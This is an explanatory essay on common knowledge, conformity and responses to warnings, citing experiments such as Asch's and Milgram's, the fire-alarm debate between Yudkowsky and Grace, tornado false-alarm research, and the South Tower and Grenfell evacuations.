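Some actions are worthwhile only if others act too. For example, two night-shift workers may both think that a smell of gas is dangerous. Their manager will discipline anyone who walks out alone, but he can't discipline both, so each wants to leave if the other will. If neither knows that the other is worried too, both may stay.

Suppose a woman leaves a man a note offering to walk out with him at midnight. He reads it, but she doesn't know that he has, so she may not dare to go. He realises this, and may not dare to go either. He can send a reply, but then he won't know whether she received it. Each message removes one doubt but leaves another. If they talk face to face, the plan becomes common knowledge, which means that both know of it, both know that the other knows, and so on.

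*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas et al., 2014) tested whether people act on this difference. In one version, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, participants played bakers deciding whether to make hot dog buns. The buns were worth making only if the butcher made hot dogs, which he would do only if the price was high enough.

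When a messenger told the price to the baker but not the butcher, about 10% of participants took the risk. When both knew the price but neither was sure what the other knew, just under half did. Still more took it when a loudspeaker announced the same price to everyone.

Nobody can think through an endless series of "she knows that he knows". In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) propose that people take a shortcut by treating an event as common knowledge when they see that everyone witnessed it openly. The researchers gave participants stories in which two characters learned of an event such as a car crash. In some stories the characters saw it together, and in others one of them learned about it privately.

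When the characters had seen the event together, participants were 76% confident in attributing beliefs two levels deep to them, and 73% confident at six levels. When asked whether the characters had reason to hold such beliefs to any depth, participants answered yes 63% of the time for public events, and 23% of the time even when one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge. People therefore recognise common knowledge fairly well, but sometimes assume it exists when it doesn't.

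De Freitas and colleagues give the example of neighbours who each see vandalism in a courtyard through a gap in their curtains. They all know about it, but it is not common knowledge, because none of them can see the others watching. The same can happen when people notice smoke but say nothing. If someone says "I can smell smoke", the others may learn nothing new about the smoke, but each now knows that everybody has heard.

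Pinker's book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows . . .*, which he introduces in *From Game Theory to Gossip*, applies the same idea to money, power and everyday life. The idea applies less obviously to danger, because a person who leaves a burning building is safer even if nobody follows. Leaving with others mainly spares that person embarrassment. Common knowledge matters much more when the protective action needs several people, such as a walkout or a decision to shut down a plant.

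### How well do people judge what others think?

Without common knowledge, people have to guess each other's views, and they can be badly wrong. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes. On average, people guessed that only 43% of their fellow citizens would be willing. The average guess was too low in every country.

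This looks like pluralistic ignorance on a global scale, and it might hold back action. People whose guess was one percentage point higher were about half a percentage point more likely to say they would contribute themselves. If the guess caused the willingness, correcting an error of 26 points would raise willingness by about 12 points. But willingness could instead shape the guess, since people who are willing to pay may assume that others are too.

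Experiments that correct the error have had disappointing results. *What we think others think and do about climate change* (Geiger and colleagues, 2025) found that people in 11 countries underestimated how common pro-climate views were, by between 7.5% (Indonesia) and 20.8% (Brazil). Telling people the true level of agreement was largely ineffective, though it made them slightly more willing to express their views. A German experiment, *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, produced a lasting change in what people thought others believed, but its effects on their own beliefs were minimal and short-lived.

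Some researchers doubt that pluralistic ignorance is the right description. One told Carbon Brief, for *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, that people are just bad at making such estimates. The preprint *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* reports that people both overestimate and underestimate public engagement in climate action. Poor estimation could explain part of the global gap, since people who have no idea may guess close to half. But it can't easily explain why the average guess, 43%, was below half when the true figure was well above it.

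The 69% might also overstate how many people would actually pay, because they can tell an interviewer they would without having to do it. If so, the guess of 43% might be closer to the share who would pay than to the share who said they would. The survey is good evidence that people misjudge what others say, but weaker evidence that they misjudge what others will do.

These results suggest that telling people most others are privately worried may not make them act on a warning. It might do more in a smoky room, because people there can act immediately and see at once whether others join in, but the climate experiments don't test this.

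### What difference does one ally make?

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s show how much one visible dissenter can change. Each participant sat in a group and said aloud which of three lines was as long as another line. People working alone almost never got it wrong. But the other members of the group were actors, and on certain rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn. On those rounds, participants went along with them about a third of the time.

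When one actor gave the right answer, participants went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. His answer was evidence for the right line, which could by itself explain the drop, but participants also made far fewer mistakes when Asch had the dissenter give an answer even more wrong than the majority's. Although that dissenter gave them no reason to choose the right line, he showed them that someone could disagree with the group, and perhaps also that the group was less reliable than it seemed.

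Asch's participants could see the answer for themselves, so his results apply best to people who have noticed the danger but hesitate to say so. Someone who can't tell smoke from steam needs information as well as permission to speak up, and a companion who says "that looks like smoke to me" provides both.

### What one person can do

Someone who wants to use other people's reactions as evidence should first judge the danger for themselves. They could put a rough number on it, or at least decide what they would do if they were alone. After seeing how others react, they can't easily tell how much of their belief came from the warning sign itself. Their first impression is also useful to the others if they share it.

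He should then ask people what they have seen, such as whether they looked in the corridor. Asking a colleague whether she is worried is less useful, because she may have copied the feeling from others or may prefer to hide it. If she did look, her calm could cut the odds of fire to a third, as in the example above. If nobody has looked, a room full of calm people gives him almost no reason to stay, and one of them should go and check at once.

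If someone who smells burning says so, they can break a cascade in which people stay calm because others seem calm, or make another person readier to act. They don't have to claim that there is a fire. Asking "I can smell burning, can you?" risks less embarrassment than announcing an emergency. It also makes the smell common knowledge, so that everyone present knows the others are aware of it too.

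Deciding in advance what will trigger action also helps. Someone might decide to leave if he sees smoke, whatever anyone else is doing, or to investigate if a burning smell lasts more than 30 seconds. He can set the threshold calmly, before anyone is watching him, by weighing what he would give up by leaving against the harm he would risk by staying. Once the condition is met, he doesn't have to decide whether he is frightened enough to move. If he has told his colleagues about the rule, he can leave without seeming to accuse them of carelessness.

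A person's trigger for leaving has to be something he can observe. "I'll leave if it gets serious" doesn't work, because he may keep looking to others to judge whether it is serious. The trigger must also come early enough, since waiting until smoke makes it hard to breathe could be fatal.

All this advice follows from the models and the experiments on conformity. It is less certain how well the advice works in real emergencies, when people are hurried, distracted or half asleep. But most of it takes only a few seconds to follow, which is worthwhile in a fire even for a small chance of leaving earlier.

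### When should one person defer to the group?

If everyone follows their own judgement, more people will also act by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies cases in which any one member of a group can take a step that affects all of them. Even if every member wants the best for the group, the one who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

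The formula for the seizure victim's chance of getting help from several bystanders also gives the chance of a false alarm. If five people each have an independent 10% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If all five must instead agree before anyone sounds an alarm, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking there is no danger, the group has the same 41% chance of failing to sound a necessary alarm.

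Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples include Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and became a notorious pest.

They suggest three remedies. People can pool their information and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't, each can assume, when estimating the value of the step, that everyone else has judged it a bad idea, and so require stronger evidence before taking it. In their model, with four people, each should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds zero by one standard deviation of the error in the estimates. Finally, people can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a vote, an existing rule or one chosen person.

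How much to defer to other people's calm depends on how harmful it would be to ignore a real danger and how harmful it would be to act on a false alarm. Suppose five people each notice a real danger 60% of the time, raise a false alarm 10% of the time, and judge independently.

| Who can sound the alarm | False alarm when there is no danger | No alarm when the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen person | 10% | 40% |
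| Any of the five | 41% | 1% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 32% |
| All five together | 0.001% | 92% |

If the danger is real one time in a hundred, letting anyone sound the alarm is better than a majority vote whenever the loss it would prevent is more than about 130 times the loss from responding. That ratio is 42,000 for leaving a burning building, based on the earlier figures. People should therefore accept many false alarms about fires. They should be more willing to wait for a majority if a false alarm would cause a tenth as much loss as the danger.

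The calculation assumes that false alarms don't make people ignore later alarms, and that the five people don't all make the same mistake. If they have all read the same misleading report, a majority vote gives much less protection than the table shows, and letting anyone act adds fewer false alarms.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most others with access to them presumably disagreed with doing so. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures. They also accept that more conformity would make things worse in a group that already discourages people from acting alone.

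Being in a group often discourages people from acting on ambiguous signs of danger, as the smoke experiment shows. The argument for deferring to other people's calm is therefore weak when the action is to ask a question, go and look, or leave a room, because these are easy to reverse and don't commit anyone else. It is much stronger when others can't undo the action, such as publishing the details of a dangerous virus.

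Deferring to others is also right when they know more. A guest who smells burning should believe a cook who has just looked in the kitchen and found burnt toast. If the cook hasn't looked either, the guest should ask him to, and shouldn't wait long for the answer.

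## Why do people leave for an alarm when they stay for smoke?

Whole offices leave when a fire alarm sounds, while most students in the smoke experiment who had company stayed in their seats. People leave even though most who hear an alarm expect it to be false. Burnt toast can set one off, so an alarm is a much less reliable guide to whether there is a fire than a cook who has just checked the kitchen.

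In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, proposed that people leave for a fire alarm because the alarm makes it common knowledge that they can do so without looking foolish. Everyone in the building hears it and knows that the others hear it too. He considers an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, and he could not recall ever leaving a building for an alarm when there was a real fire.

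People who hesitate over smoke may believe they do so because they don't want to waste effort on a fire that might not be real. Yudkowsky argues that if this were the reason, they would hesitate even more over an alarm, which is less likely than smoke to mean a fire. Since they leave readily for alarms, he thinks the fear of looking foolish is what holds them back when they see smoke.

The argument holds only if the same people, in the same place, would leave for an alarm but stay for smoke. The smoke experiment doesn't show that they would, because its participants sat among strangers in an unfamiliar waiting room, whereas many people who leave for an alarm are in a school, dormitory or office where they have practised leaving.

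Katja Grace's 2021 essay replying to Yudkowsky gives examples of people ignoring alarms. In the filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant who sat with actors stayed even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and many grew increasingly nervous. They responded readily when a person in a vest told them to go. Grace also cites a 1979 fire in a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving.

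The films show that a calm group can still influence people when an alarm sounds. But they include only a few people, so we can't tell from them how common such behaviour is, and Grace isn't sure that the alarm in the store sounded early enough to help.

### What else could an alarm do?

Grace asks what an alarm makes common knowledge. There usually isn't a fire when one sounds, so it can hardly be that there is one. If it is that there is a small chance of fire, people still have to agree on how large a chance justifies leaving. If it is that leaving is the right thing to do, everyone must somehow have learned that alarms mean this. She adds that people sometimes ignore alarms, so nobody who hears one can be sure the others think it is time to go.

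That demand for certainty is too strict. People usually treat an event as common knowledge if everyone witnesses it openly, and they will act on a good guess about what others think. Her point about learning is stronger. A bell can make its ringing common knowledge, but people must already share an understanding of what the ringing means.

She suggests several other ways an alarm could work, and each makes its own predictions.

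An alarm may give cautious people evidence that doesn't depend on their own judgement. When Grace gets up to look for a fire because she smells smoke, people often think she is foolish, but she could seem reasonable if she did the same for an alarm. If this is how alarms work, they should mainly help people who are already worried, and a friend willing to say "that's smoke" should help in much the same way.

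People may also welcome a reason other than fear to leave. Someone whose frail mother insists on going outside at the first sign of smoke can leave for her sake. Grace thinks beer outside would work too. On this view, any respectable excuse should get people out, even one unrelated to fire.

People may leave for an alarm because the noise is unbearable, even if they are sure there is no fire. Grace remembers fleeing the horrible sound of the alarm in an Oxford dormitory so often that she stopped worrying about fire. If people leave because of the noise, a louder alarm should empty a building faster, whatever they believe about the alarm.

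Authority is another possible explanation, and Grace thinks it accounts for a large part of the response. Students who stay in a dormitory during an alarm may have to argue with the university police or the fire brigade, so leaving doesn't show that they are scared. If she is right, people should respond well to alarms where someone will enforce evacuation and poorly at home. An official should also be able to get people to leave when the alarm has failed to.

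A norm could have a similar effect even if no one enforces it, because people would leave when leaving is considered cooperative. If so, their response should depend on local custom and weaken when they see others staying.

Some people may leave when an alarm sounds because they had already decided they would. Someone who says, "I'm not too worried about this smoke, but if the alarm goes off, I'll go outside," has a reason to leave later that doesn't make him look frightened. If so, people who have made such a plan should respond to the alarm more often than people who haven't.

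Finally, the alarm may simply alert people who hadn't noticed the fire. Grace searched for stories of alarms saving lives and found ones about people who were asleep or in another part of the building. She suspects that alerting such people is a large part of how alarms help, although she also recalls data suggesting that most people who die in fires are awake. If she is right, an alarm should help much less when people can already see smoke, which would partly resolve Yudkowsky's puzzle.

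### Five evacuations of one station

The best test of these ideas comes from an underground station in Newcastle, England. In *To Prevent 'Panic' In An Underground Emergency*, Proulx and Sime (1991) describe evacuating it five times, ringing the bell each time but changing the information passengers received. They measured how long people took to start moving, how long the station took to clear and whether people behaved appropriately.

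| What passengers heard or saw | Start to move, concourse (min:s) | Start to move, foot of escalator (min:s) | Station clear (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell only | 8:15 | 9:00 | 14:47 |
| Bell and two staff | 2:15 | 3:00 | 8:00 |
| Bell and brief announcements that gave little direction | 1:15 | 7:40 | 10:30 |
| Bell, two staff and announcements telling people what to do | 1:15 | 1:30 | 6:45 |
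| Bell and improved announcements telling people what to do | 1:30 | 1:00 | 5:45 |

With the bell alone, people took more than eight minutes to start moving. With clear spoken instructions, they started within a minute and a half, and the station emptied in less than half the time.

The researchers ran each version only once. Passengers watch each other, so if the first few ignore a bell, many others may do the same. A hundred passengers in one evacuation are therefore closer to one independent observation than to a hundred. The one-minute difference between the last two clearance times could easily be due to chance, and regular passengers may have learned from earlier runs. But neither chance nor learning easily explains why the delay shrank from eight minutes to about one.

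The result is a problem for the simplest version of Yudkowsky's account. A bell ringing through a station is about as public as a warning signal can be, yet people stayed. He could reply that passengers had never learned what to do when the bell rang. Mileti and Sorensen observe that most people don't remember siren patterns without intensive training, which supports this reply. But then much of the effect he attributes to common knowledge comes from the training, or from whatever else gives an alarm its meaning.

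The bell alerted passengers who had seen no sign of fire, but that was not enough to get them moving. The noise did not drive them out either, though a bell may be easier to bear in a large station than in a dormitory corridor. The experiment is a weaker test of the impersonal evidence explanation, which requires people to be worried already, because these passengers had no smoke to worry about.

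People respond better to authority. Adding two members of staff cut the delay in the concourse by six minutes. However, the improved announcements without extra staff worked about as well as the other directive announcements with extra staff, so people didn't need an official in front of them.

Authority seems to need clear instructions to be effective. The brief announcements came over the same public address system as the directive ones, presumably with the same authority, but people at the foot of the escalator took more than seven minutes to start moving. Proulx and Sime conclude that passengers need prompt instructions that explain what is happening, what to do and why. This matches the Protective Action Decision Model, in which people delay while they have unanswered questions. The experiment can't separate the effect of an order from that of an explanation, because the best announcements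 contained both.

Later writers drew similar lessons. SHP Online's *Far from the madding crowd* reports that passengers evacuated most efficiently when they heard that there was a fire and where in the station it was. The article criticises designers who assume that crowds will panic and so provide wide exits and a simple alarm instead of better communication. In *Crowd facilities, management and communications in disasters*, Sime (1999) used official inquiries and the station evacuations, which he modelled on the King's Cross fire, to argue that misconceptions about panic delay public warnings. He wanted managers to give the public enough information early, and to plan for the time people need both to respond and to reach an exit.

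Trained staff also seem to help get people out of shops quickly. In research published in 2000, Shields and Boyce studied unannounced evacuations of four Marks and Spencer stores, where staff told customers to leave. On average, customers began to leave in under a minute. The stores also had alarms, so the study doesn't show what staff would achieve alone, but the contrast with the bell in Newcastle is large.

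### How often is a fire alarm false?

Yudkowsky's explanation starts from the claim that an alarm is weak evidence of fire. Fire Risk Assessment Network's *Fire Statistics*, which reproduces official figures for England, shows that fire services attended 158,659 fires and 260,577 false alarms about fire in the year to June 2026. About 62% of these incidents were therefore false alarms.

That percentage mixes alarms with people's reports. Equipment caused 178,003 of the false alarms, people acting in good faith caused 77,028, and the other 5,546 were malicious.

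There were also 39,478 fires in homes and other buildings. Even if automatic alarms had reported every one of them, only about 18% of the automatic alarms that fire services attended would have been real. The actual share must be lower, because people reported many of these fires themselves. It may be lower still among all alarms, since staff silence many false ones without calling anyone, although people also put out some real fires without help.

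People's reports are much more reliable than automatic alarms. About 67% of their good-faith reports were correct if people reported every fire, and about 61% if automatic alarms reported all the building fires and people reported the rest. A sign of fire that someone considers worth reporting is therefore better evidence than an automatic alarm. This supports Yudkowsky's premise, although someone who calls the fire service has often seen more than smoke under a door.

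False alarms about fire are also a persistent problem. They made up 43% of incidents English fire services attended in the year to June 2024, the same share as ten years earlier, according to the official *Fire and rescue incident statistics*. They are common in flats, where the same residents may hear them repeatedly. News on the Block's *Over 56,000 emergency callouts for false alarms in purpose-built flats* puts purpose-built flats at about 22% of the national total in the year to March 2026.

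By the earlier calculation, it is still worth leaving when an alarm sounds, even if only one in 500 is real. But people who have repeatedly evacuated for false alarms, such as those set off by burnt toast, may not think so.

### Do false alarms teach people to ignore warnings?

Most of the evidence about the general public comes from tornado warnings, because the US National Weather Service records which warnings prove false. About 75% of tornado warnings nationwide have been false, a proportion called the false-alarm ratio.

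*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held constant, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

They also estimate that the fall in the national ratio over those years reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. But issuing fewer warnings also means missing more tornadoes, and Simmons and Sutter found no net gain in lives from trading one kind of error for the other. Forecasters have since raised their threshold for warnings anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes how this reduces false alarms but misses more tornadoes and gives people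 less time to take cover.

Casualty records can't show whether people died because they ignored the warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of the event what they had done. People were less likely to take shelter in counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. In the statistical model, a rise of ten percentage points in that share cut the odds of sheltering by about 40%.

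People seemed unaware of the ratio that predicted their behaviour. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (very frequent), although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. Their ratings did not predict whether they acted. Perhaps people learn from false alarms without counting them, but the counties could also differ in other ways. For example, if storms in some counties look threatening on radar but mild from the ground, forecasters there will issue more false warnings and people who look outside will see less reason to shelter. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

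The survey also offers some support for Grace's idea about prior commitment. Households without an emergency plan had less than half the odds of taking any protective action, compared with households that had one. A plan may make action easier, but families that make plans may already be more cautious.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether its residents had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

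This study had less chance of detecting an effect, partly because most participants lived in counties with similar false alarm rates. On average, about 88% of warnings in their counties had been false, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. Participants also had to recall what they had done, possibly long afterwards. People who remember acting on a warning may be the ones who notice when nothing happens, which could explain why those who perceived more false alarms reported acting more.

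In another experiment, researchers at the University of Washington tested how false alarms affect people's willingness to follow winter weather warnings. PreventionWeb describes the result as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people not complying, while Lim and colleagues cite the same research for finding that a lower false-alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance. Both descriptions could be right if a long run of false alarms reduces compliance somewhat but a modest improvement in accuracy does little to restore it.

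Together, these studies suggest that a modest cry-wolf effect for tornado warnings is more likely than none. The casualty records and the survey of recent behaviour both support the effect, and the main study against it had little variation in its data. But Lim and colleagues list other findings on both sides, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Their survey also helps explain why the effect isn't larger. When a warning proved false, people mostly felt relieved and grateful. On a five-point scale, relief rose 1.6 points from its level during the warning, while embarrassment rose only 0.1. This fits Yudkowsky's idea that a public warning protects people from looking foolish, although most people shelter at home, where few others can see them.

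### Alarms that sound all day

Hospital monitors sound far more often than tornado sirens. In a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital and found that about 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm if they had been exposed to more of these unnecessary ones in the previous two hours.

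This looks like alarm fatigue, in which frequent false alarms make people slower or less likely to respond. Some of the delay could have other causes, since a nurse may already know that a monitor keeps sounding because of a loose sensor, or may be busy with other patients. But we would expect this pattern if people learn from false alarms.

Lim and colleagues cite laboratory research by the psychologist James Bliss, which suggests that people learn to respond to alarms roughly in proportion to how likely they think the danger is. This habit can be dangerous. If one alarm in ten is real and someone responds to one in ten without being able to tell which are real, he will on average miss 90% of the real ones.

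One obvious reason nurses and the public respond differently is how often they hear warnings. The counties in the southeastern surveys averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years, or roughly one every five months. A nurse can hear more than 13 alarms in a single shift, and so has far more chances to learn that an alarm usually means nothing.

She also finds out quickly whether each alarm was real. Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody routinely tells the public that a tornado warning was false, or why. A family that shelters for half an hour and hears no more about it may assume the tornado touched down a few miles away. Many of the people they surveyed considered a warning justified even if no tornado came.

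Alarms also differ in what people give up by responding. If a nurse spends one minute checking each alarm and only one in a hundred needs action, she spends 100 minutes for every useful check while other patients wait, so some delay may be reasonable. If only one in a hundred fire alarms signalled a real fire, leaving the building would still be clearly worthwhile.

These differences may also be why Kuligowski, who studied buildings, takes the cry-wolf effect more seriously than Mileti and Sorensen do. An office fire alarm sounds less often than a hospital monitor, but the same people hear it repeatedly, learn within minutes that there was no fire and may never find out what set it off. A building manager can give them some reason to take the next alarm seriously by telling them what caused the last one and what she has done about it.

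## When does an official instruction move people, and when does it hold them in place?

Clear instructions got passengers out of the Newcastle station much faster than a bell alone. Evacuating for a hurricane is harder, because a household may have to leave home for days, pay for a hotel and sit in traffic, and the storm may miss them anyway. Official warnings still seem to get people to leave.

*Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) combined 38 studies of responses to real hurricane warnings with 11 studies of what people expected to do in an imaginary hurricane. Official warnings consistently affected whether households left, as did other people's behaviour, the sight of storm conditions, living in a mobile home or a high-risk area, and expecting severe personal harm. Demographic differences had weaker effects.

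These studies find a consistent effect, but they can easily exaggerate its size. Officials order evacuations where the sea is likely to flood, and people there have other reasons to leave. Suppose two-thirds of beachfront households would leave without any order, but only one-third of households a few miles inland would. If officials ordered only the beachfront to evacuate and persuaded nobody, households with an order would still be twice as likely to leave. Researchers can adjust for location, but not for everything that residents and officials both know about a storm.

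In the United States, a voluntary evacuation order advises people to leave and a mandatory order tells them they must, although the police rarely force anyone out. More people tend to leave under mandatory orders, but part of the difference may come from the danger itself, because officials reserve these orders for the most dangerous places and storms. Memory may also widen the gap, since someone who stayed home may later recall a mandatory order as voluntary.

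Some of the difference between mandatory and voluntary orders is probably real, even without enforcement. A household that hears "mandatory" learns that officials consider the danger serious, whereas one under a voluntary order has to decide for itself whether it needs protection.

Orders also fail when people think they apply to somebody else. On PreventionWeb, the psychologist Roxane Cohen Silver describes a survey of more than 1,600 Floridians, taken in the 60 hours before Hurricane Irma arrived and again some weeks later. In the initial analysis, people's own sense of risk best predicted who left. Some people saw the risk where they lived differently from officials.

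Most of this research is about whether people left, but when they left also matters. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Affecting Households' Evacuation Departure Timing*, returned to data from 1,036 households affected by Hurricanes Katrina and Rita because researchers had paid relatively little attention to timing. Evacuation can also kill. As people fled the Houston area before Rita in 2005, a bus carrying nursing-home residents caught fire and 23 of them died. Officials therefore sometimes have good reason to tell people to stay where they are.

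### The South Tower

On 11 September 2001, a hijacked plane hit the North Tower of the World Trade Center in New York at 8:46. Another hit the South Tower sixteen minutes later. In between, people in the South Tower had to decide whether a fire in the building next door was a reason to leave.

At 8:49 a.m. on September 11, 2001, the South Tower's deputy fire safety director told his counterpart in the North Tower that he would not order an evacuation until he heard from "the boss from the Fire Department or somebody". This followed protocol, according to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks. The Commission says that at about this time an announcement told people in the South Tower that their building was safe and advised them to stay in or return to their offices.

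In American RadioWorks' *The Response on the Ground*, Brian Clark, who worked on the 84th floor, recalls hearing that Building 2 was secure, that there was no need to evacuate, and that anyone already on the way down could take the lift back up.

*Federal Building and Fire Safety Investigation of the World Trade Center Disaster* (2005), by the US standards institute NIST, puts the first building-wide announcement later, at 9:00. It drew on more than 1,000 new interviews with survivors. At 9:02, about a minute before the plane hit, a second announcement told people that they might wish to begin an orderly evacuation "if conditions on your floor warrant".

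Meanwhile, the Port Authority's police were telling callers to leave. At 8:49, an officer told a caller from the bank Morgan Stanley that everybody should get out, and at 8:53 police told another caller that everyone on the 95th floor should come down. Morgan Stanley occupied more than 20 floors, and its security staff evacuated them on their own initiative. Among the 77 survivors in NIST's telephone survey who received information without looking for it, 35% got instructions to stay and 26% to leave.

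Between 86% and 91% of survivors had started to leave before the plane hit, without waiting for the officials to agree, and 41% were already outside. The most common reason they gave was what they had seen of the North Tower (26%), followed by someone telling them to evacuate (21%), fear (17%) and seeing friends or colleagues leave (11%). No building-wide announcement had mentioned evacuation before 9:02, so the people who told them to go were presumably managers, colleagues, fire wardens or police.

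Some people took the first announcement as an order and others as a suggestion. One woman on a floor in the 60s went back to her desk after an announcement and rang her family. She got ready to leave when two colleagues told her that people were jumping from the other tower. A survivor from a floor in the 50s had started down the stairs, but remembered being the floor's fire warden and took a lift back up to look for others. The warden was still there when the plane hit. In *Terror Defeated*, Kuligowski (2011) draws on interviews with 245 survivors of both towers and argues that people acted on the meaning they gave the situation. That meaning depended on what they could see, hear and feel, and on their training, experience and role.

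No one knows how many people died because of the announcement. NIST estimates that 630 occupants of the South Tower died, only 11 of whom had started below the 78th floor, the lowest the plane hit. About three-quarters of the people above that floor got below it in time. These figures imply that roughly 2,500 people started the morning on the upper floors, so if another 1% of them had left in time, about 25 more people would have survived.

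The survey can't show how many of the dead had followed the advice, because it could reach only survivors. Timing also matters, because an announcement at 8:49 could have held people back for nearly a quarter of an hour, while one at 9:00 came when most of the eventual survivors were already moving.

The North Tower is a rough comparison. Staff there tried repeatedly to order an evacuation, but the plane had damaged the equipment and nobody heard them. Half of the survivors from the lower and middle floors still left their floor within three minutes, while in the South Tower it took four or five minutes for half to leave. People in the North Tower had felt the impact, which probably explains at least some of the difference. Most people will leave without an official instruction when the signs of danger are that strong.

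The 9/11 Commission concluded that a firm and prompt order to evacuate would probably have led many people to safety. It still found the advice to stay understandable. Nobody seems to have thought that a second plane might come, moving thousands of people is dangerous in itself, and conditions outside were hazardous. One survivor told NIST about walking out at 9:03, as the second plane hit, and getting a piece of metal in the arm.

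The Commission was more critical of telling people who had reached the lobby to go back up. Stanley Praimnath, who worked for a bank in the tower, told the Commission's staff that a security guard asked where he was going, said the building was safe and sent him back to his office. His account also appears in American RadioWorks. The guards could have kept people in the lobby, safe from falling debris and close to an exit if the building turned out to be unsafe, or perhaps sent them out through the underground concourse.

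### Grenfell Tower

The wrong advice remained in place for at most fourteen minutes in the South Tower, but at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, it remained in place for about an hour after the danger should have been clear. A fire that started in a fourth-floor kitchen shortly before 1am on 14 June 2017 reached the combustible cladding and spread up the building, killing seventy-two people.

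The London Fire Brigade usually advised residents of tower blocks to "stay put". This advice rests on the assumption that a fire will not spread beyond the flat where it starts, as Legal Action Group's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry phase 1 report published* explains. If the walls, floors and doors hold back the fire until firefighters put it out, residents elsewhere are safer at home than on a staircase that may contain smoke. Grenfell had only one staircase, which firefighters needed to go up.

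The rule for when to act shows why this advice can be right in most fires and disastrous in a few. Suppose the risk of death is 1 in 1,000 for residents who go down the stairs. For those who stay, it is zero if the fire is contained and 20% if it isn't. Residents should then leave once the chance that the fire is spreading is above 0.001 ÷ 0.2, or 1 in 200. That chance may well be lower in an ordinary kitchen fire, but it is far higher when flames are passing other people's windows.

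Delay makes the decision harder. If smoke fills the staircase and the risk of going down it rises to 1 in 20, the threshold for ordering people to leave rises to 1 in 4. A commander who waits for better evidence then needs much more of it, because leaving has become much more dangerous.

The fire engineer Barbara Lane, an expert witness for the public inquiry, concluded that the stay-put advice had "effectively failed" by 1:26, 32 minutes after the first emergency call (Inside Housing, *‘Stay put’ failed almost 90 minutes before Grenfell residents told to leave*). The inquiry concluded that the brigade should have withdrawn the advice between 1:30 and 1:50. Residents kept hearing it until 2:47, according to Apps in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 54*. The brigade was therefore 57 to 77 minutes late by the inquiry's timing, and 81 minutes late by Lane's.

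Most people in the building escaped, many by leaving early against the advice. Others rang the emergency number, where operators who couldn't see the tower told them to stay in their flats.

The commander at the scene had the authority to withdraw the advice, unlike the deputy director in the South Tower, who was waiting for someone else. But staying put had become "an article of faith" in the brigade, and senior officers found departing from it unthinkable. Legal Action Group reports that the inquiry's chairman, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, called the brigade's planning for such fires "gravely inadequate". The building also had no general fire alarm, so a commander who changed his mind had to rely on telephone operators and on firefighters going from door to door.

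The Grenfell inquiry found that "many more lives" would have been saved if senior officers had evacuated the tower earlier. Diane Abbott, then the opposition's spokeswoman on home affairs, called the discussion of the stay-put advice a "diversion" from the cladding, which did not comply with building regulations (Inside Housing, *Grenfell Inquiry was absolutely wrong to scapegoat the firefighters, say Labour MPs*). The cladding explains why an ordinary kitchen fire became a disaster, and firefighters had not put it there. But a fire brigade can't assume that every building follows the regulations, so it needs a way to notice when a building is failing.

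### Why would people follow an instruction they doubt?

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s are the best-known research on obedience. Participants thought they were helping with a study of learning. Each time a man in another room gave a wrong answer, they were told to give him an electric shock 15 volts stronger than the last, up to 450 volts. The man was an actor and received no shocks. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue.

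Milgram ran more than twenty versions of his obedience experiment. Three are relevant to the disasters above because they changed who gave the orders or who else was in the room.

| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| One experimenter in the room | 65% (26 of 40) |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | about 21% |
| Two experimenters disagree | 0% (0 of 20) |
| Two fellow participants, in fact actors, refuse to go on | 10% (4 of 40) |

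In the version with two experimenters, at 150 volts one told the participant to stop and the other told him to go on. Eighteen of the 20 participants stopped there.

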